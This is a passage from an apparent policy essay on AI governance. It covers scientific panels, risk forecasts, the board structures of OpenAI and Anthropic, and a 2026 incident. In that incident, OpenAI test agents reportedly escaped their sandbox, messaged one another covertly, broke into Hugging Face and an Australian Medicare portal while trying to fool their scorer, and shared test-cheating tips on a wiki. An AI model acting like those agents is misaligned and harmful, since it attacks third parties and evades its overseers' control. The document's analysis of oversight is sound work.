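Bengio also takes part in the debate himself. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that deploying models that could evade human control was "not acceptable", and he has compared the current path to playing Russian roulette with humanity, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). This doesn't show that the report he chairs is biased, since dozens of people with other views work on it, but a government that dislikes its findings can easily cite his role as a reason to dismiss them.

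### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, he chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, and members serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly then appointed the 40. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and that their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

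Countries negotiated over conflicts of interest from the beginning. One UN (2025) draft of the panel's terms encouraged candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, while another UN (2025) draft required them to do so when nominated and throughout their term. The stricter wording still relied on disclosure, which informs the appointing body but does not remove anyone.

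When the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members, Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, according to the UN record of the meeting. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one person without opposing the other 39, and it abstained. The list was approved by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay and the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, voting against.

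Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel summarises evidence and may not prescribe policy. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI. It presents an annual report to a meeting of governments and can publish shorter briefs. The first brief, in September 2026, dealt with the July incident at OpenAI. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel set out a list of options that month, which is probably as close as it can come to giving advice. It cannot order a developer to stop work or hand over test results. The European Union's scientific panel can at least send a formal alert to a regulator.

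### The comparison with climate science

People often compare both bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying report. If the participants cannot agree on a conclusion, the rules require them to explain the differing views and to record them if anyone asks.

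This gives governments a stake in the result, so a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate accepted. But delegates can remove material that embarrasses their governments. In 2014 several governments had figures on emissions by country income group removed from a summary, although the material stayed in the full report.

Neither AI body copies this procedure. Bengio's team decides the wording of the International AI Safety Report, so no government can strike out a finding, but no government has endorsed one either. Speed is another reason to avoid line-by-line approval. The IPCC takes five to eight years to complete each full round of reports, while Bengio's team found even a yearly report too slow and published two updates in autumn 2025. Giving up governments' endorsement is probably worthwhile for a technology that changes this fast, provided that someone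 with power reads the result.

### Whether forecasts of catastrophe should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to support such an estimate. An insurer can count past cases, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they regard as a guess that looks precise because it is expressed as a number.

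Experience will not soon separate good guesses about the risk of catastrophe from bad ones. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% a year and another puts it a hundred times lower, at 0.01%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the first expert is right and 99.9% if the second is, so that outcome would favour the second expert by only 1.1 to one.

Forecasts are also hard to compare because they define catastrophe differently. A panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The superforecasters of 2022 had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01%. But the experts counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters were considering the deaths of a tenth of humanity. A politician who saw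 only the percentages would badly misjudge how far the two groups disagreed.

The usual argument for acting on uncertain forecasts is that governments cannot avoid relying on some estimate of the risk. A government that permits a release because the evidence is unsettled is treating the risk as small. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites what it calls tentative extrapolations, which suggest that AI systems will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028. If the extrapolations are roughly right, these systems may arrive before the evidence about the dangers is settled. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

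How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose it costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. It is worth taking if extinction would be a loss of more than about 330 units at the specialists' estimate of 3%, or about 2,600 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Anyone who counts extinction as a loss of 10,000 units should therefore support the precaution whichever group is right. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned this way, because both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats.

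Narayanan and Kapoor could accept many cheap precautions too, since they favour measures that make society more resilient whatever the true risk. Their objection is strongest against costly ones, such as a long ban on training larger models. If the harm were 10,000, and the ban cost 10 and also removed a tenth of the risk, the specialists' figure would justify the ban but the superforecasters' would not.

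## Company boards: OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust

A developer can take a costly precaution before governments agree on the size of the risk, but someone in the company has to be willing to give up the money. The board of directors usually makes the final decision. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, gave their boards unusual structures because their founders expected profit to conflict with safety.

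### Whom an ordinary board answers to

The shareholders of an American company elect its directors, usually every year. The directors approve major decisions and hire the chief executive, whom they can dismiss at any time. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, they monitor the managers on the shareholders' behalf. If they do this badly, shareholders can replace them or sell their shares to a buyer who will.

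Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision, so directors may refuse to sell a dangerous product because an accident could ruin the company. They have less freedom to sacrifice profit openly for outsiders' benefit. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a measure Craigslist's directors had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly because they had defended it as protecting a culture of public service rather than the value of the shares.

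Delaware also allows companies to become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other affected people and a stated public purpose. Anthropic chose this form but thought it insufficient because, as it explained when it announced its trust, the law permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Only shareholders with sizeable holdings can sue over how directors strike the balance.

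### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computers it needed, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' profits. For the earliest investors, the cap was 100 times their stake. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and most of them could not own shares in the subsidiary. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

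Investors could not vote the directors out, because the directors chose their own successors. This protected the board from commercial pressure, but it also meant nobody outside the boardroom had elected the directors or had much reason to defend them.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. A majority of directors could do this without anyone else's consent. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

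The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Toner gave some in May 2024, when she said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Former directors also testified in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026).

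However, the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's next board, found in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the memo.

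Brockman resigned on the evening of the dismissal, and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. When talks failed on Sunday night, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

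Many employees admired Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it had dismissed him. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

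The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but the firing failed because they could not make anyone work for his replacement. Even if they had let OpenAI collapse, its work would have continued at Microsoft, which no charity controlled. Microsoft had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and an open offer to its staff. The directors might have kept more of the staff if they had published their evidence at once. Unlike Boeing's chief engineer, who never received the warnings about MCAS, they had a long memo, but they kept it to themselves.

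Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call the wider danger "Ben & Jerry's risk". According to Fortune's account of their paper, people appointed to guard a company's mission may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intend. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board keep authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling ice cream there. Similarly, if an AI company's board blocks a model, the company's researchers might leave for a less careful rival.

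This objection is strongest against a sudden dismissal that the staff oppose. Employees would have much less reason to leave if a board delayed one release for a month and explained why. The events of 2023 show that a board needs some support from staff and investors to remove a popular chief executive, but they don't show that a board could never stop a dangerous model.

### The 2025 restructuring

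In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its charity would give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. These officials enforce charity law, so they could have sued to block the change.

The final version took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with no cap on investors' profits. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

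- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
- The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation. It can demand safeguards, or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
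- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

This gives the safety committee written stop authority, which few other bodies in the industry have. That authority is clearest over releases, though, and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved agents the company was still testing.

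The committee's independence is less certain. At the start, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who wasn't also on the company's board. To remove the company's board for ignoring Kolter, the Foundation's other directors would have to dismiss themselves. The Foundation also pays for its charitable work out of its stake in the company, so a long delay to a profitable model would leave it with less to give away. The rule against weighing financial interests on safety questions should help, but directors can follow it sincerely and still be more easily convinced by evidence that a model is safe.

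The main improvement since 2023 is that public officials can now question OpenAI's directors. The attorneys general have a written agreement to enforce and can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the terms. They are a forum in Bovens's sense, and the old board answered to no such body. They still depend on OpenAI for information about what happens inside the company, and neither office specialises in AI.

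Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, had tried to undo the restructuring in court. He sued in 2024 and eventually sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a return to the earlier structure. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, in May 2026 nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to know much earlier.

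The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed all of Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The restructuring stands, although the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Someone with no commercial interest would have been a more credible challenger, but few such people have both the legal right to sue and the money to do it.

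### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They kept ordinary investors but let outsiders with no financial interest in the company choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects and removes a majority of the board through a special class of stock. That majority is four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to persuade or replace directors who can.

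The trust was set up with five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government. After a departure from the board in May 2026, Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, could find only three trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust,
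- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined in January, according to Anthropic (2026), but was not on Kingston's list.

Kingston thought the trustees could represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but had less to offer on the danger of losing control of AI. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees do not need to be AI researchers to choose competent directors, but they face Goldman's problem of choosing between experts they cannot fully judge, and many of the experts they can most easily consult work for Anthropic. The board's safety and risk committee faces the same problem. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the head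 of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

#### An empty seat

Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of its board. Five weeks later Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found the seat still empty on 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders.

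Under the corporate charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have carried an ordinary decision over the objections of all three trust directors. He would have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal and could not have broken a tie, but a tied motion would still have failed. The trust had a majority of the seats but lost its majority of votes for more than four months because it left one seat empty.

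Outsiders could not be sure which directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust, and loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen him. Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, as the trust's choice.

#### Who can change the trust

The trustees are agents too, and someone has to be able to remove them if they become incompetent or corrupt. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the arrangement could originally be amended in three ways. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained its board majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required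 majority would rise over time.

The last route protects investors from bad trustees, but it also lets them remove good ones who cost them money. How easily investors can use it depends on the exact majority required, and Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops wrote in October. The corporate charter gave shareholders no way to overrule the trust.

Anthropic's public listing gave its seven co-founders more power. They jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Other employees hold shares that carry votes on a few issues. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where staff forced the board to give way, the trust would then have to win over Anthropic's staff. An employee with valuable shares and a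 friendly relationship with the chief executive may not judge neutrally whether the trustees are right.

The founders' share also stops ordinary investors from forcing a reckless release, which is the danger Anthropic emphasises. It protects the public only as long as the founders remain more cautious than investors. If the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their share and the employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

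Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which would otherwise have had only independent members. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but it has also allowed a senior manager to help choose the board's members.

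Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above the offer price, valuing the company at around $2 trillion. They then lost some of that gain. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to delay one model. A halt of several years would be much harder, because Anthropic would still owe most of the money it has committed.

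### The dropped pledge to pause

Boards and trusts determine who has the power to stop AI development, and safety frameworks are supposed to set out when to use that power. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level listed the precautions required for models with certain capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became more capable before the precautions were ready. OpenAI followed with its own framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

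Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going.

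Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer and a careless one are both close to building a dangerous system, and the careful one has a 60% chance of finishing first. The first system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe if the careful developer built it and 15% if the careless one did, so the total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. If the careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards, the risk from its system falls to 2%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 20%, and the total risk rises to 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.4%.

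Anthropic's argument holds with these numbers, but if the rival's risk were below 6.5%, the pause would reduce the total risk. The argument therefore depends on the rival being considerably more dangerous, which a competitor is badly placed to judge. It also assumes that the rival ignores the pause. If the rival paused as well, both risks might fall without either company falling behind.

Critics also object that the old promise to pause mattered most when competition was close, because a company that is far ahead can pause with little loss and hardly needs a promise. The new policy lifts the obligation when competitors are close, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to continue, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is. Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment at which anyone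 raises the alarm.

Anthropic can reply that leaving in place a promise it expected to break would have been worse, because governments and customers might have relied on it. This is a fair defence of announcing the change openly, but it also shows how little the original promise could guarantee. Under the earlier policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trust had no veto. The new policy took effect seven weeks before Anthropic announced that the trust's directors made up a majority of the board.

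OpenAI had already included a similar exception in its April 2025 framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies reserve this right, one reckless release could weaken safeguards across the industry without any company violating its own policy.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic gave up its pledge, both companies paused some of their work anyway. They did so after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

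| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and training in higher-risk simulated settings | Several weeks for the training, announced on 31 August |
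| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |

OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported the September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

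These decisions count against the strongest version of the competition argument. OpenAI stopped work several times with rivals close behind it, yet staff did not leave in large numbers and investors did not force out the management. But the August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. A company might be slower to pause over a danger that had not yet embarrassed it.

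The companies made these decisions without an order from a court or regulator. They announced the decisions in the company's name, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust insisted on a pause, approved one or heard about it afterwards. This matters for the next dispute because a chief executive who chose to stop can also choose to restart. If a committee had ordered a pause against management's wishes, that would be much better evidence that it could do so again.

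On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI. A short delay to fix a known fault would be consistent with both statements. If a fault took a year to fix while a competitor went ahead, Anthropic could not both keep the promise and follow the strategy it described to investors.

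## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what employees knew and could say

A promise to stop work until a system is safe depends on somebody noticing the danger and telling the people who can stop it. In 2026, OpenAI employees saw early signs of a serious problem more than six weeks before it harmed another company, but nobody with the authority to act understood the signs.

That July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. The agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, left their closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which OpenAI had not intended. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 took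 part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for a way to fool the program that scored their test.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The dates concerning Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, come from emails and texts that an Australian minister released in November, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

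| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave each other messages | An internal team saw some of this | OpenAI names nobody |
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody | Nobody |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test can continue | OpenAI does not name who received the advice |
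| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | Responders, and leaders who miss the significance of the agents' messages | The developer of the service's software, about a flaw in it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody | Nobody |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Staff know only what Hugging Face has published | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
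| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | Security staff, then executives | Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| By 12 August | A review of past runs uncovers the Medicare breach | The security team | Nobody in Australia |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on Hugging Face | – | The public |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | – | A public inbox for security tips |

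Until mid-July, OpenAI's failure differed from Boeing's. Boeing's engineers had a clear test result and did not pass it on, whereas at OpenAI an internal team, the on-call staff and the incident responders each saw part of a pattern that nobody had put together. The UN scientific panel took a similar view in its September brief. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The company's leaders, like the public, were therefore unaware of the pattern.

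OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but METR had no mandate to check that claim. Other developers had not been looking either. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three break-ins, and later a fourth.

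### The wiki episode

OpenAI's August report left out another episode. For about two months from mid-May, its agents had exchanged tips on cheating in tests through a little-used German wiki for programmers. Two outside researchers found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August, and Reuters broke the story in early September. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI officials had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that researchers found the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. OpenAI has not said when it found out. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports the company's explanation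 that the episode resembled unintended behaviour it had already described in public.

According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* quotes the company as saying that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Both statements could be true, because executives could have asked for silence without any lawyer discouraging an investigation.

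### Who had a duty to tell

In May and June, OpenAI's own rules determined whether an employee had to pass on a warning. The company has since promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test, so the earlier rules were probably vague. An engineer who kept quiet about the odd traffic may have broken no rule, like the Boeing representatives who knew about the failed simulator test.

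Once OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The legal requirements are less clear. Nolan writes that no American law obliged OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two in the most severe cases, but Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI signed do not cover an event like the wiki episode. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the episode but would not say when.

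The Medicare delay is harder to excuse. Services Australia, the agency responsible, could not repair a weakness it did not know about, and OpenAI had documented the breach at least 29 days before it emailed the agency. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email, three months after the break-in. Nobody knew about the breach for about the first 54 days, and only OpenAI knew for the next 29.

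OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

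### The METR and Redwood investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two they had planned. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because the investigators had said the records they had were incomplete. It first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work and eventually supplied about 1,300. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

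METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Three people could not read so many long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that its AI assistants were often unreliable and probably made mistakes that nobody caught.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded

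- the unauthorised activity in May,
- the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were adequate.

METR therefore could not establish which employees had known about the problem or why they had not stopped the tests, and the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. But it admitted in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies. It had worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

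David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after the wreckage was gone. A day before the agreement, METR had written that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

These criticisms are fair, but METR still corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and it got more data by pointing out gaps. However, it could not compel OpenAI to answer. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The office does not need the company's permission to ask what employees knew in May.

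### The October dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three researchers who had worked on safety. thezvi writes that they had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face.

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated the handling of information internally before it dismissed the researchers. They disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong and whether the alleged wrongdoing was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's first statement also referred to work with an outside evaluator, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

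Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

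OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length but does not describe the breach.

Some evidence supports OpenAI. All three had commented publicly on AI's dangers in September, while they still worked there. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. The company also kept dealing with METR, which published an account on 22 October of weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. But a company may tolerate employees' opinions and still punish them for releasing embarrassing facts.

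In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his safety concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot judge who is right in either case without seeing what the employees shared.

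The dismissals could discourage other employees from communicating with METR, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three people. An employee who does not know which message to METR led to the dismissals may decide to send none. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, without discussing the three individuals.

### Protection for employees who speak

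Two years earlier, in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. He also said that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so, although Vox published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements.

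That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to

- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks,
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation,
- support open criticism, and
- not punish staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

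The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. Lawmakers have since responded to part of this complaint.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
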